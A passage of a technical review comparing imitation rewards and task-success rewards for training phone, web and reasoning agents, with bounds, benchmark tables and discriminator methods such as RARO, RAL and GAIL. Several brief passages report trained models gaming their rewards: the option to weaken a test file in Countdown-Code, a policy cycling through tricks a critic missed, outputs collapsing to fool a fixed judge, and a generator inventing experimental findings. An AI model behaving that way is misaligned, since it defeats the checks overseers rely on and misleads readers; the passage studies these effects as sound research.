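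Results can change considerably when faulty labels are removed. Yang and colleagues retested the GUI-R1 models on 398 AndroidControl steps after filtering out such labels. Given only the overall goal, the larger GUI-R1 model matched the expert on 39.7% of steps, compared with 46.5% for the Qwen model of the same size and family. The smaller GUI-R1 model did slightly better than its Qwen counterpart, at 40.0% against 36.4%. The retest also judged clicks by a different rule, so label errors may not explain the whole difference from the earlier results.

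### Equal step accuracy, unequal guarantees

Step accuracy is cheap to measure, so developers would like to use it to predict how many tasks an agent will complete. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the task success rate:

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M_off − η).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- J is the probability that the agent completes the task when it acts for itself.
- H is the maximum number of steps in an attempt.
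- M_off is the step accuracy, or the average probability that the agent takes the expert's action on a recorded screen.
- η (eta) is the average probability, on the same recorded screens, that the agent takes a valid action other than the expert's.
- C measures how far the agent's own attempts stray from the recordings. For every screen and every step number, divide the probability that the agent is on that screen at that step by the screen's share of the recordings. C is the largest of these ratios.

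The bound assumes that the expert's recorded action is always valid and that every failed attempt contains at least one invalid action. It also assumes that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings, because calculating C would then require dividing by zero.

On recorded screens, the agent takes an invalid action with average probability 1 − M_off − η. On the screens it reaches by itself, this probability is at most C times as high. The chance of at least one invalid action in H steps is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so it is at most H × C × (1 − M_off − η). An attempt without any invalid action succeeds, so the probability of failure can't exceed this amount.

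A developer who looked only at step accuracy would rate two agents equally if both scored 0.90, even if their guaranteed success rates were very different. Suppose the task has H = 10 and C = 1. The first agent chooses a valid action other than the expert's 8% of the time (η = 0.08) and an invalid action 2% of the time, so the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.8. The second agent never chooses a valid alternative (η = 0), so 10% of its choices are invalid and its guaranteed minimum is 1 − 10 × 0.10 = 0.

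These figures are lower bounds, so a guarantee of 0 doesn't mean that the second agent always fails. If each agent's mistakes were independent and any one of them ruined the attempt, the second agent would succeed in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰) and the first in about 82%. If the agents could correct some mistakes, for example by changing a 3 back to a 2 before paying, both would do better.

Setting C = 1 is also generous under the paper's definition. If an order passes through ten different pages, each page makes up a tenth of the recordings, but every attempt starts on the first page, so the ratio for that page at the first step is 10 even for an agent that copies the experts perfectly. With C = 10, the first agent's guarantee drops to 1 − 10 × 10 × 0.02 = −1, which is no guarantee. The proof still works if C instead compares how often screens occur over whole attempts, and then C = 1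 describes an agent that visits each page as often as the experts did. Under either definition, the bound is more useful for identifying what step accuracy leaves out than for predicting success.

A smaller example in the paper shows that step accuracy and success can move in opposite directions. It has one decision and three possible actions: the expert's, another valid one and an invalid one. In the shop, these could be typing 2, pressing plus and typing 3.

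| | Types 2 (expert's action) | Presses plus (also valid) | Types 3 (invalid) | Step accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Second policy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The second policy matches the expert twice as often but succeeds far less often, because most of the probability taken from the plus button went to the wrong order. The success rates here are exact.

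The example doesn't establish that training would turn the first policy into the second. We can check by following idealised training on the match reward, with a separate adjustable weight for each action. At first, training makes wrong orders more common. The agent presses plus seven times as often as it types 3, so plus receives most of the penalties, and the other two actions share the probability it loses. For each percentage point that plus loses at first, typing 2 (the expert's action) gains about 0.9 and typing 3 (the wrong order) gains about 0.1. But the harm in this simple case is small and temporary, because the share of wrong orders peaks at about 11% and then declines, and the expert's action eventually takes over.

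Real agents face less favourable conditions because they use the same network for thousands of different screens, and they may never learn to reproduce the expert's choice reliably on all of them. Yang and colleagues add that concentrating on the expert's action leaves an agent with fewer alternatives when something goes wrong. For example, an agent that has unlearned clicking the plus button has no fallback on a page where the quantity box doesn't accept typing.

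### Smaller penalties for mismatches

Since a match is more informative than a mismatch, Yang and colleagues keep the full reward for matches and shrink some of the penalties for mismatches. For each recorded screen, GRPO gives the below-average actions in the group a negative weight. Their method multiplies only these weights, by a factor

λ = min(λ₀ + κp, 1),

where p is the share of the group that matched the expert, and λ₀ and κ are settings that the developer chooses. For the model with 4 billion parameters, λ₀ was 0.5 and κ was 1.5, with eight actions in a group. If one action matches the expert, the penalties for the other seven shrink to 69% of their usual size. With two matches they shrink to 88%, and from three matches upwards they keep their full size.

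The reasoning is that an agent which rarely matches the expert may be taking another valid route, while an agent which usually matches is more likely to be wrong when it doesn't. But an agent may also match rarely because it is wrong. The method slows the loss of valid alternatives but doesn't identify them, because it applies the same factor to every mismatch in a group, so pressing plus and typing 3 still receive equal penalties.

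Yang and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter model with and without this change. Both versions used a KL penalty, a training term that keeps the policy close to the model before reinforcement learning. With the change, the success rate rose from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld, where a program checks the final state of a simulated phone. On WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of 154 tasks on locally hosted websites, it rose from 22.2% to 24.4%, averaged over four runs. Both benchmarks are better evidence than step accuracy because they measure completed tasks. But the gains are small, with the AndroidWorld improvement amounting to four more tasks out of 115.

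The settings also matter a great deal, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. For their 7-billion-parameter model they chose λ₀ = 1.4 and κ = −0.5. These values leave every penalty at full size unless seven of the eight actions match, and then shrink the one remaining penalty by less than 4%. This is the reverse of the reasoning above. On a 3-billion-parameter model they also tried multiplying all penalties by a constant. Factors of 0.75 and 0.9 gave success rates of 19.1% and 20.0% on AndroidWorld, against 25.2% for their standard model of that size. Many mismatches are real mistakes, and an agent learns less from those mistakes when the penalties for all mismatches are weaker.

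Filtering the training data may also reduce the problem. Before training, Yang and colleagues had another model predict the action at each recorded step ten times, and dropped steps where fewer than 30% of its predictions matched the expert's action. This removes faulty labels, but probably also some screens where several actions are valid. The agent then receives fewer undeserved penalties, but gets less practice on such screens.

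### Crediting more than one route

Comparing actions by meaning could give some credit to a different action with the same effect. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to score how similar each step of a failed attempt is to each step of a reference trajectory. Rewarding this similarity directly would let an agent earn credit for repeatedly reloading a page or retrying an action without making progress. The method therefore gives credit only when a step is similar enough to a part of the reference that comes later than any part already matched. This prevents repetition from earning credit, but it also fixes the order of the work. If the reference sets the quantity and then chooses a colour, an agent that does the same two things in reverse can earn credit for only one of them.

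*LiteGUI* (2026) supplies the missing information by having people verify a set of valid actions for each screen, and its reward takes the whole set into account. In one version of the training, the program finds the valid action closest to what the agent proposed and gives it to a teacher model as guidance. An agent that tried to click near the plus button would then get help with pressing plus, instead of a correction towards typing. People must work out the valid actions for every training screen, and a correct action that they overlook still counts as a mistake.

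## Does task success fall while the imitation reward rises?

Task success can fall while the imitation reward rises, and researchers have seen this happen in agents that operate phones, websites and desktops. In many other cases, training on an imitation reward made agents complete more tasks. These findings are compatible because success can rise early in training, as the agent stops making obvious mistakes, and fall later while the reward keeps rising.

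### Better steps, fewer finished tasks

The most direct observation comes from *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which describes phone and web agents built at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. After an initial stage of training on general interface data, the developers applied GRPO to recorded steps with a similarity reward. This reward covers the same things as GUI-R1's (format, action type, and position or typed text) but gives partial credit for nearly correct positions and text.

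Gao and colleagues found that during this training, step accuracy rose steadily on both mobile and web benchmarks, while the task success rate peaked and then declined. They plot these curves but don't discuss how large the decline was.

Gao and colleagues' explanation is that the reward improves individual actions but doesn't help the agent combine them into a complete attempt. That would account for task success being lower than step accuracy, but not for its decline. If every step had the same independent chance of being right and one mistake ruined the attempt, raising step accuracy from 80% to 85% would raise success on a ten-step task from 11% to 20%. Success may fall because the agent does worse on screens that its own actions lead to, or because it stops taking valid actions that step accuracy doesn't count as correct. They also mention a mismatch between the training data and real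 benchmarks, which would fit the first possibility.

To correct the problem, they added a stage of reinforcement learning in which the agent attempts whole tasks on live devices and earns its reward for completing them. A program checks results that the system records, such as a changed setting, and a model judges the other tasks from the final screenshot. A successful attempt of T steps earns

R_comp × η^((T − T_min) / T_min),

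where R_comp is the reward for completion, T_min is the length of the shortest successful attempt in the group, and η is a positive number no greater than 1. A failed attempt earns no completion reward, and any output that the program can't read as an action incurs a penalty.

Suppose the shortest successful order in the online shop takes 8 steps through the search bar, and a successful run through the menu takes 12. With η at 0.9, the menu run earns 95% of the full reward, while a search run that orders three units earns nothing. Shorter successful runs still earn more, but the reward doesn't depend on how closely the agent matches a demonstrator.

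Gao and colleagues report the following success rates on AndroidWorld, the set of simulated phone tasks:

| Model size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After the similarity reward (%) | After the completion reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 39.0 | 45.3 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 57.0 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| 30 billion | 67.1 | 68.0 | 75.5 |

The similarity reward helped all three models, though the largest model gained only 0.9 points, or about one task out of 116. If the developers stopped training near the peak of the success curve, these figures don't include the later decline. Success rose by 7.5 to 14.5 points in the stage that introduced the completion reward. That stage also let the agent practise on live screens, gave it new tasks, and added a KL penalty and a bonus for varied actions, so the change of reward may account for only part of the gain.

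### Equal rewards, unequal success

Yang and colleagues, who proved the bound relating step accuracy to task success, also compared training with and without a KL penalty in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The runs they compared started from the same fine-tuned model. Training rewards with and without the penalty largely overlapped. But without the penalty, AndroidWorld success fell noticeably while the reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would not have seen the decline.

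Without the penalty, accuracy on held-out AndroidControl steps also got worse, unlike in the UI-Venus result, where step accuracy on the benchmarks kept rising. The policy's entropy also fell sharply, meaning the agent's choice of actions became less varied.

Yang and colleagues then compared step accuracy with AndroidWorld success across checkpoints, the versions of the models saved during training. The correlation was 0.89 for runs with the penalty and 0.63 for runs without it, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They conclude that the penalty makes step accuracy a better predictor of success.

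The evidence for a difference between the correlations is weaker than it looks. Judging from the reported significance levels, each group has about 14 checkpoints. With so few, a standard test gives p ≈ 0.11, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in nine if there were no real difference. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 14 independent models would. Pooling two model sizes may have raised both correlations, because the larger model tends to do better on both measures.

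### Why staying near the starting policy helps

Yang and colleagues base their explanation on two factors in their bound that step accuracy does not measure: the agent's use of other valid actions and its drift onto screens that are rare in the recordings. A KL penalty limits changes in both.

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose training kept the divergence between the new policy and the starting policy to at most ε on every screen. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of any set of actions to √(ε/2), which is 0.1 when ε = 0.02. If the agent pressed the plus button on 30% of its visits to the quantity page before reinforcement learning, it would still press it on at least 20% afterwards, even though doing so adds nothing to the reward.

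The same limit slows the agent's drift away from the screens its fine-tuning prepared it for. If the two policies differ by at most 0.1 at each step, then after three steps their chances of being on any given set of screens differ by at most 0.3. After ten steps, this bound reaches 1 and is no longer informative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

The formal guarantee is even weaker. Yang and colleagues show that the mismatch factor C can grow by at most H√(2ε)/ρ, where H is the number of steps and ρ is the rarest screen's share of the recordings. For ten steps, ε = 0.02 and 1,000 equally common screens, C could grow by as much as 2,000. The guarantee also assumes a cap on divergence on every screen, but the actual penalty only discourages divergence on training screens. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect a benefit but can't predict its size.

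A KL penalty that keeps a model near its starting policy also preserves that policy's faults. The starting models here had already been trained on demonstrations, so the penalty would preserve any preference for the experts' routes that the models had picked up during that fine-tuning.

### Many agents improve anyway

The same experiments provide equally direct evidence that a matching reward can help. After fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model completed 15 of 115 AndroidWorld tasks (13.0%). Reinforcement learning on the matching reward raised this to 25 tasks (21.7%) without the KL penalty and 29 (25.2%) with it.

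Yang and colleagues also started training from a model they had fine-tuned by a simpler method. It reached 20.9% with the penalty and 17.4% without, again a difference of four tasks. But stronger penalties did not help the first starting model, which reached 21.7% with a penalty ten times as strong, the same as with no penalty, and 20.0% with one fifty times as strong.

A success rate of 25% on 115 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, so single evaluations can't reliably rank these settings. The gain over the starting model is easier to trust because it is larger and appears at every penalty strength. A likely reason is that the starting model, which completes only 13% of tasks, makes many simple mistakes, such as tapping the wrong icon, and rewarding the expert's action corrects them.

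### Separating the causes

At least three things could make success fall under a matching reward:

- **Uncredited valid actions:** The reward penalises actions that would have worked, so the agent stops using them.
- **Unfamiliar states:** The agent's own actions take it to screens that the recordings don't cover, where training has never scored it.
- **Overfitting to the demonstrator:** The agent learns the expert's particular choices on the training screens and becomes less able to do anything else.

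These causes can reinforce one another, but some of the evidence helps to separate them.

The UI-Venus curves are evidence against simple overfitting, because step accuracy on benchmarks was still improving when task success fell. They don't show whether success fell because the reward didn't credit some valid actions or because the agent reached unfamiliar states. Overfitting is a more plausible explanation for the GUI-Libra runs without a penalty, where accuracy on held-out steps also fell.

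Sampling several actions for the same step gives further evidence of overfitting. When the agent received only the overall goal on AndroidControl, the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model matched the expert at least once in four tries on 64.6% of steps. Reinforcement learning without the penalty lowered this to 58.0%, even though it raised single-try accuracy from 44.5% to 49.8%, so the additional tries helped less. On recorded web steps, both figures rose even without the penalty.

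Yang and colleagues also ran a control in which two models learned to click an element that the instruction described. This task takes one action and has one correct target, so no correct action goes uncredited and the model can't drift onto unfamiliar screens. Performance rose and then levelled off after about 200 training steps, without the large drops seen on multi-step tasks, even when they removed the KL penalty. So removing the penalty isn't enough to cause a decline. But the control removes both uncredited actions and unfamiliar states, so it can't show which matters more.

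*LiteGUI* provides the best evidence on uncredited actions, because its researchers changed how many actions the reward accepted while keeping the model, the recorded screens and the algorithm the same. They started from a 2-billion-parameter agent that had learned by distillation, a form of training in which a small model imitates a larger model's probabilities. They then applied GRPO without a KL penalty and tested the agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and on Lite-Bench, their own set of 160 tasks. Some runs also gave credit for the quality of the agent's written plan, as judged by another model. The figures are averages over five runs:

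| Reward after distillation | OSWorld success (%) | Lite-Bench success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 11.56 | 55.88 |
| One reference action | 6.56 | 52.94 |
| One reference action, plus plan quality | 8.13 | 59.20 |
| Any verified valid action | 11.84 | 60.58 |
| Any verified valid action, plus plan quality | 13.24 | 63.13 |

Rewarding agents for matching one reference action cut OSWorld success by more than two fifths. Rewarding any action that people had verified as valid removed the loss, but improved on the distilled model by only 0.28 points. This is plausible given the scoring rule, which gives the action type a weight of 10 and typed text a weight of 4, then divides by the total. If the expert typed 2 into the shop's quantity box, an agent that types 3 matches the action type and earns 10/14, or 0.71, while one that presses the plus button earns 0. Once the list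 of valid actions includes pressing plus, that action earns 1 and typing 3 still earns 0.71, so the reward ranks the valid action above the wrong one.

The comparison makes uncredited actions the best explanation for this decline, but the other causes may also have contributed. Accepting more actions gives the agent less reason to narrow its behaviour to the reference, so it may also reduce overfitting. The extra labels could have compensated for poor reference actions. Adding the plan score recovered 1.57 points on OSWorld without crediting any more actions, so a better list of valid actions isn't the only change that helps.

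The starting model also matters. *LiteGUI* reports OSWorld success of only 3.25% after ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations instead of distillation, and GRPO without the extra valid actions raised this slightly, to 3.77%. The better, distilled agent presumably had more working routes, and it lost far more from being held to one of them.

Agents may fail because they reach unfamiliar states. In ordinary offline training, every step follows a history of the expert's actions. *UI-S1* (2025) argues that agents trained this way never learn to process their own earlier outputs or recover from errors. Its method uses recorded attempts to simulate live ones, and patches the simulated attempt where the agent departs from the recording. A clean test of this cause would keep the matching reward fixed and change only whether the agent practises from its own earlier actions. The live stage of UI-Venus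 also changed the reward, so it doesn't isolate this cause.

*KlaskTron-IL*, the benchmark built on a table game, offers related evidence from behaviour cloning, which uses no reward. As its researchers increased the number of recorded steps from 80,000 to 5 million, the share of variation in the expert's actions that the agent could predict (R²) rose from 0.44 to 0.67. Yet the agent's results neither improved nor declined, staying about 0.015 goals per episode below the expert's. This plateau is consistent with small errors taking the agent into positions it hasn't learned to handle, but the researchers have not separated that effect from the influence of the opponent, who also determines which positions arise.

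### Testing what a reward measures

Before training an agent on a reward, a developer can check whether the reward measures success or resemblance to the expert. The developer compares the reward's scores for successful attempts that look unlike the expert's with its scores for failed attempts that look like them. Ordinary accuracy can fail to show that a reward measures resemblance, because success and resemblance usually occur together.

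Suppose a developer tests a reward on 50 successful and 50 failed orders. The agent used the search bar in 45 of the successes and 5 of the failures, and the menu in the rest. A reward that detects only the search bar would score the success higher in 81% of success–failure pairs, score both equally in 18%, and score the failure higher in 1%. That 1% includes every pair in which the successful run used the menu and the failed run used the search bar.

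The test therefore needs enough examples of all four combinations of success and resemblance. In a mock shop with a task checker, the developer could disable the search bar to collect successful runs that use the menus instead. For failures that resemble the expert's runs, they could replay an expert's run with the quantity changed to three, so that the later pages also show the wrong order. They could then measure how much the outcome and the route each affect the score while the other stays the same.

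A reward that gives some credit for success may still fail this test, as the discriminator would in the earlier shop example where the agent's success rate had dropped to 50%. Xu and Denil's check on held-out demonstrations and failures might not reveal such a failure, because all its known successes came from demonstrators.

Training can create new faults because it changes the agent and may also change a discriminator. Developers should compare the training reward, accuracy on held-out recorded steps and task success at the same checkpoints. If the reward rises while the other two fall, as in the GUI-Libra runs without a penalty, overfitting is a likely cause. If held-out accuracy rises while task success falls, as in UI-Venus, developers should look for actions the reward doesn't credit and states unfamiliar to the agent. Confirming a small decline requires repeated evaluations or many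 tasks, because a difference of a few points may be noise on a benchmark the size of AndroidWorld.

Developers can also test a discriminator by changing one input at a time and seeing how the score responds. *KlaskTron-IL* reports such a test, run after its GAIL agent settled into waiting passively near the centre of the board. The researchers took recorded moments of expert play, varied only the distance between the player's peg and the ball, and scored each version. The score fell consistently as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of −1.0.

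The perfect rank correlation shows that the discriminator's score changed in a consistent direction with distance from the ball, but the score stayed between 0.50 and 0.52 across the whole range of distances. Under GAIL's original reward, an agent would earn only about 7% more per step close to the ball than far from it. Such a weak incentive could explain the passive play, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

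The discriminator may instead have relied on the size of the actions. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, whereas the agent commanded its maximum of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. The researchers also paused the discriminator's training whenever it correctly identified more than 75% of the agent's samples, which may have kept its scores close together. They tested only one trained GAIL policy, and they treat the result as a measure of the discriminator's sensitivity to distance, not as an explanation of the agent's failure. Varying the size of the expert's commands in the same way, with the positions held fixed, would show how much the score depends on speed.

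## When does resembling an expert require solving the task?

Resembling an expert requires solving the task when mistakes are the clearest sign that an attempt is not the expert's. Two methods for language models, RARO and Reinforced Adversarial Learning, nearly meet this condition on questions with short answers. Their imitation rewards often raised accuracy nearly as much as rewards from a task checker did, and sometimes as much or more. A robot policy also learned to complete a task from a reward for moving like its teacher. These results apply only partly to agents that work through many pages or files, because a discriminator can use much more than the final answer to tell those agents from the expert.

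### A critic that compares two answers

Cai and colleagues designed RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) for questions that have expert answers but no checker. One language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and gives an answer. As the critic, a form of discriminator, it receives the question and two unlabeled answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

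In the mathematics experiments, the critic earns a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for picking the policy's answer. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The critic's expected reward is therefore higher for declaring a tie than for guessing whenever its chance of guessing right is below 55%. If the critic can't tell the policy's answer from the expert's, the policy earns about 0.6, but if the policy's answer contains an obvious mistake, it earns close to 0.

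In one example, the task was to make 24 from the numbers 20, 45, 10 and 23. One answer was (45 − 23) + (20 / 10) and the other was (20 + 45 × 2) − 23. The critic worked out that the first equals 24 and the second 87, and chose the first. The reward depends on identifying the expert's answer, but the prompt asked the critic from the start which answer was correct.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on two tasks that do have checkers, which they kept out of its reward. Countdown consists of puzzles like the one above, and DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown and one with 7 billion on DeepMath:

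| Training | Countdown (%) | DeepMath (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.0 | 44.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's answers | 40.7 | 42.3 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 |
| Reward from a task checker | 57.7 | 66.2 |

RARO achieved 94% of the checker's improvement on Countdown and 60% on DeepMath. The 3.3-point gap on Countdown could be sampling error, but the 8.7-point gap on DeepMath is too large to be.

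The difference probably arises because DeepMath answers are harder to check. A Countdown solution can be checked in a few arithmetic steps, even though finding it takes a search through many combinations. Checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again, and because the critic is the same model as the policy, it will often fail on the same problems. The critic can safely declare a tie when the two answers match, but it may also declare one when they differ and it can't work out which is right. The wrong answer then earns the same 0.6 as a right one.

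A further test gives more direct evidence that the critic detects correctness. Cai and colleagues had the larger model answer each DeepMath question 16 times, then ran a knockout tournament in which the critic chose between pairs of answers. Because all the answers came from the policy, the critic could gain little from recognizing habits that distinguish the policy from the expert. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. The original model also improved with the same procedure, from 44.2% to 50.8%, so it already had some ability to pick correct answers before RARO training.

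The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a smaller model that reached 41.3% on DeepMath with everything in place:

| Part removed | DeepMath accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The critic's store of past answers | 35.4 |
| The critic's reasoning | 35.9 |
| Comparison with the expert's answer | 36.9 |
| The option of a tie | 38.6 |
| Use of one model for both roles | 39.4 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the smaller drops may be noise. Without reasoning, the critic output a tie every time, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. Without the store of past answers, the policy cycled through a set of tricks, reusing old ones when the critic no longer detected them.

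Letting the critic declare a tie may also limit how much it rewards style. A critic that has to choose between two correct answers can only go by differences other than correctness. But if the expert's habits let the critic pick out the expert more than 55% of the time, it still gets a higher average reward by naming the expert than by declaring a tie.

### A judge that never sees the expert's answer

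Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), the method in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, uses a separate model as the judge. The judge sees a question and one answer, without the reasoning behind it or the expert's answer for comparison. It outputs A for an expert's answer or B for a generated one, and the probability it gives to A is the reward. The judge trains alongside the model that generates the answers.

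The researchers tested RAL on three tasks with checkers. The first was multiplying two four-digit numbers. The second was Countdown-Code, which Damani and colleagues also used and which turns the number puzzle into a small programming task. The model receives three or four numbers, a target and two Python files. It must write an expression in the first file that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. The second file tests that expression. Because the model can edit both files, it could pass by weakening the test instead of solving the puzzle. A separate check of the expression reveals whether it cheated in this way.

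The third task was to read a molecule written in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, and give its formula. Ethanol, for example, is CCO in SMILES and has the formula C2H6O.

| Training | Multiplication (accuracy, %) | Countdown-Code (average reward) | Chemistry (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the expert's answers | 0.5 | 0.449 | 94.5 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the generator | 86.1 | 0.718 | 77.3 |
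| RAL, largest judge | 94.9 | 0.878 | 81.6 |
| Reward from a task checker | 93.8 | 0.858 | 67.9 |

The Countdown-Code checker gives 1 for a submission that passes, 0.2 for a readable one that fails and 0 for an unreadable one. If every submission was readable, an average reward of 0.878 means the model passed about 85% of the time.

With the largest judges, RAL matched the checker within the margins of error on the first two tasks and beat it on chemistry. This may be because the judge, like a similarity reward, can still give different scores when every answer in a group is wrong. But ordinary fine-tuning did better than either reward on chemistry, perhaps because the task needs little explicit reasoning.

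Judge size mattered most on Countdown-Code. A judge with 14 billion parameters nearly matched the checker, and one with 32 billion surpassed it after 4,000 training steps, while smaller judges stopped helping or made the generator worse. The 32-billion-parameter judge was about 19 times as large as the generator, a ratio that would be too expensive for the largest agents. Longer training also helped. On multiplication, the judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters nearly matched the checker after 2,000 steps and fully matched it by 3,000.

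Some of these judges' prompts indicate what counts as correct. The multiplication prompt describes expert answers as exact products, and the Countdown-Code prompt lists the rules for a valid expression. The Countdown-Code judge also sees only the expression and whether the model changed the test file, so style can have little influence and tampering is obvious. The researchers had used a program to discard invalid expert solutions. The chemistry prompt doesn't explain what makes an answer right, so the chemistry result is better evidence that a judge can learn correctness from examples.

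RAL also trained for longer than the runs with a checker, and the reported figures are the best that each model reached on held-out questions. Cai and colleagues likewise chose the version of each model that scored best on validation questions. Both choices require measuring accuracy, which a developer without a checker couldn't do. Task success can peak and then decline while an imitation reward keeps rising, so such a developer might stop training at a worse point.

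### From surface cues to substance

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* attributes the results to a change in which features help the judge tell expert answers from generated ones. At first, the judge may rely on length, format or word choice. Once the generator learns to match these features, they no longer help, and the judge has to rely on deeper differences, such as whether the answer is right.

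The log-ratio behind an ideal judge's score supports this argument, because a feature that is equally common in the experts' and the learner's behavior adds nothing to the ratio. But the learner may instead match the experts' success first, so that the score comes to depend on irrelevant details, as Żołna and colleagues argued about their robots. The reward moves towards correctness only if the learner can match the experts' manner before it can match their success rate.

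For two independent features, success and manner, we can work out exactly when an ideal discriminator ranks attempts correctly. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed and m the share that follow the expert's usual manner, with subscripts E for the experts and A for the agent. A success in another manner outscores a failure in the expert's manner if

[s_E / (1 − s_E)] / [s_A / (1 − s_A)] > [m_E / (1 − m_E)] / [m_A / (1 − m_A)].

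Each side is an odds ratio, which measures how strongly a feature distinguishes the experts from the agent. Suppose the experts in the online shop succeed in 95% of their runs and the agent in 50%. The odds ratio for success is 19. If the experts use the search bar in 95% of runs and the agent in 20%, the odds ratio for searching is 76, so a failed run that uses search earns more reward than a successful run that doesn't. Suppose instead that the only difference in manner is a format that appears in 95% of the experts' answers and 90% of the agent's. The odds ratio for the format is only 2.1, so a correct answer without it earns more reward than a wrong answer with it.

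The formula also shows why the quality of the demonstrations matters. If the experts succeed in only 80% of runs, the ratio for success drops from 19 to 4. If the agent then improves to 90%, the ratio drops below 1, and an ideal discriminator scores a failure higher than a success carried out in the same manner, because the experts now fail more often than the agent. Expert answers in the RARO and RAL experiments were mostly correct, partly because the researchers had removed bad ones. Recorded demonstrations of phone and computer use are often less reliable.

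The multiplication results fit the argument about surface cues. As the generator improved, the judge's accuracy in telling its answers from the expert's fell towards 50%, but the judge still scored answers higher when they were closer to the correct product. On Countdown-Code, the judge continued to tell the answers apart better than chance. This may be because a puzzle can have several valid solutions and the expert favors some of them. If so, part of the reward still depends on matching the expert's choice among valid solutions.

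The judge has to keep learning for this process to work, because a fixed judge continues to reward whatever fools it. The RAL researchers also trained a generator to write abstracts of research papers, with real biomedical abstracts as the expert examples. In a comparison run, a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to pick the real abstract from a pair. The generator's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, which was outside the intended field. With a judge that learned alongside the generator, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their subjects remained varied.

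A judge trained only on the learner's newest answers can stop recognizing older tricks, as happened in RARO. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a discriminator's reward depends on which of the learner's answers it trains against, and uses persistent comparisons to make the reward more stable.

A judge also can't move on to a difference it can't detect. In another RAL experiment, the generator received only the title of a grant proposal and had to write its abstract. Biomedical researchers who saw a generated abstract beside the real one mistook the generated one for real in 55% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Later abstracts made more coherent arguments, with hypotheses based on preliminary findings. But the model had no experimental results, so it made the findings up. Real abstracts also report preliminary findings, and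 a judge can't tell from the title or text whether the findings are real. The RAL researchers suggest giving real results to both the generator and the judge.

### When the judge reads more than the answer

The RARO critic and the RAL judge receive answers without the reasoning that produced them. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic on the full written reasoning instead. In one comparison, on school mathematics problems, they labelled each piece of reasoning only by whether it came from the expert or the model. The resulting reward correlated more with format (0.28) than with correctness (0.18), and the model trained on it solved 31% of the problems.

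They then changed the labels so that the model's own reasoning counted as a good example whenever it reached the expert's final answer. The correlation with correctness rose to 0.47 and accuracy to 56%. Adding expert reasoning with deliberate errors as bad examples raised the correlation to 0.54 and cut the correlation with format to 0.11, though accuracy barely changed. The new labels require an expert's final answer for comparison, which is close to having a checker.

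This comparison used one model with 3 billion parameters, but it supports the concern that a longer text gives a discriminator more ways to identify its source. Fanconi and colleagues found that even with the better labels, the learned reward could rise without lasting gains in accuracy. This happened more often when the critic scored every word fragment instead of only the end. Damani and colleagues report that a discriminator alone did not improve accuracy in a bug-fixing experiment.

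Results on open-ended writing are good but harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues' larger model wrote poems that GPT-5 preferred to the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, against 5.9% after fine-tuning. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a discriminator to train a 14-billion-parameter chat model, which became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation. Style is a large part of what users want from poetry and conversation, but an overall rating from another model can't show how much of the improvement came from better content.

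### A robot rewarded for moving like its teacher

*TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested an imitation reward on a policy that acts over many steps. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a plate, in scenes that varied between attempts. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, received camera images and a written instruction. Before training with this reward, it succeeded in 26.2% of attempts, while its teacher, a model of the same design, succeeded in 93.8%.

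The researchers recorded 1,280 of the teacher's attempts and kept only the positions of eight joints at ten moments in each. A discriminator learned to tell these snapshots from the student's. Each snapshot in a new attempt earned the log-ratio reward, and GRPO compared the attempts' totals. The reward had no term for success and no direct information about the object, but the student's success rate still rose to 76.6%. A method in which the teacher scored the student's individual actions reached 81.6% with a fifth as many practice attempts.

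The teacher and student controlled the same arm, so the student didn't have to adapt the teacher's movements to a different body. The teacher usually succeeded, and the student already succeeded about a quarter of the time. In these conditions, moving more like the teacher probably meant reaching, grasping and carrying the object more reliably.

An accurate discriminator wasn't enough to improve the student. An early version that also saw the robot's actions told teacher from student with 99.8% accuracy, but the student's success rate stayed at about 25%. Limiting the discriminator to joint positions, along with other changes, didn't help until the researchers also made the policy's updates 25 times larger. These runs differed in several settings, so they don't isolate the cause.

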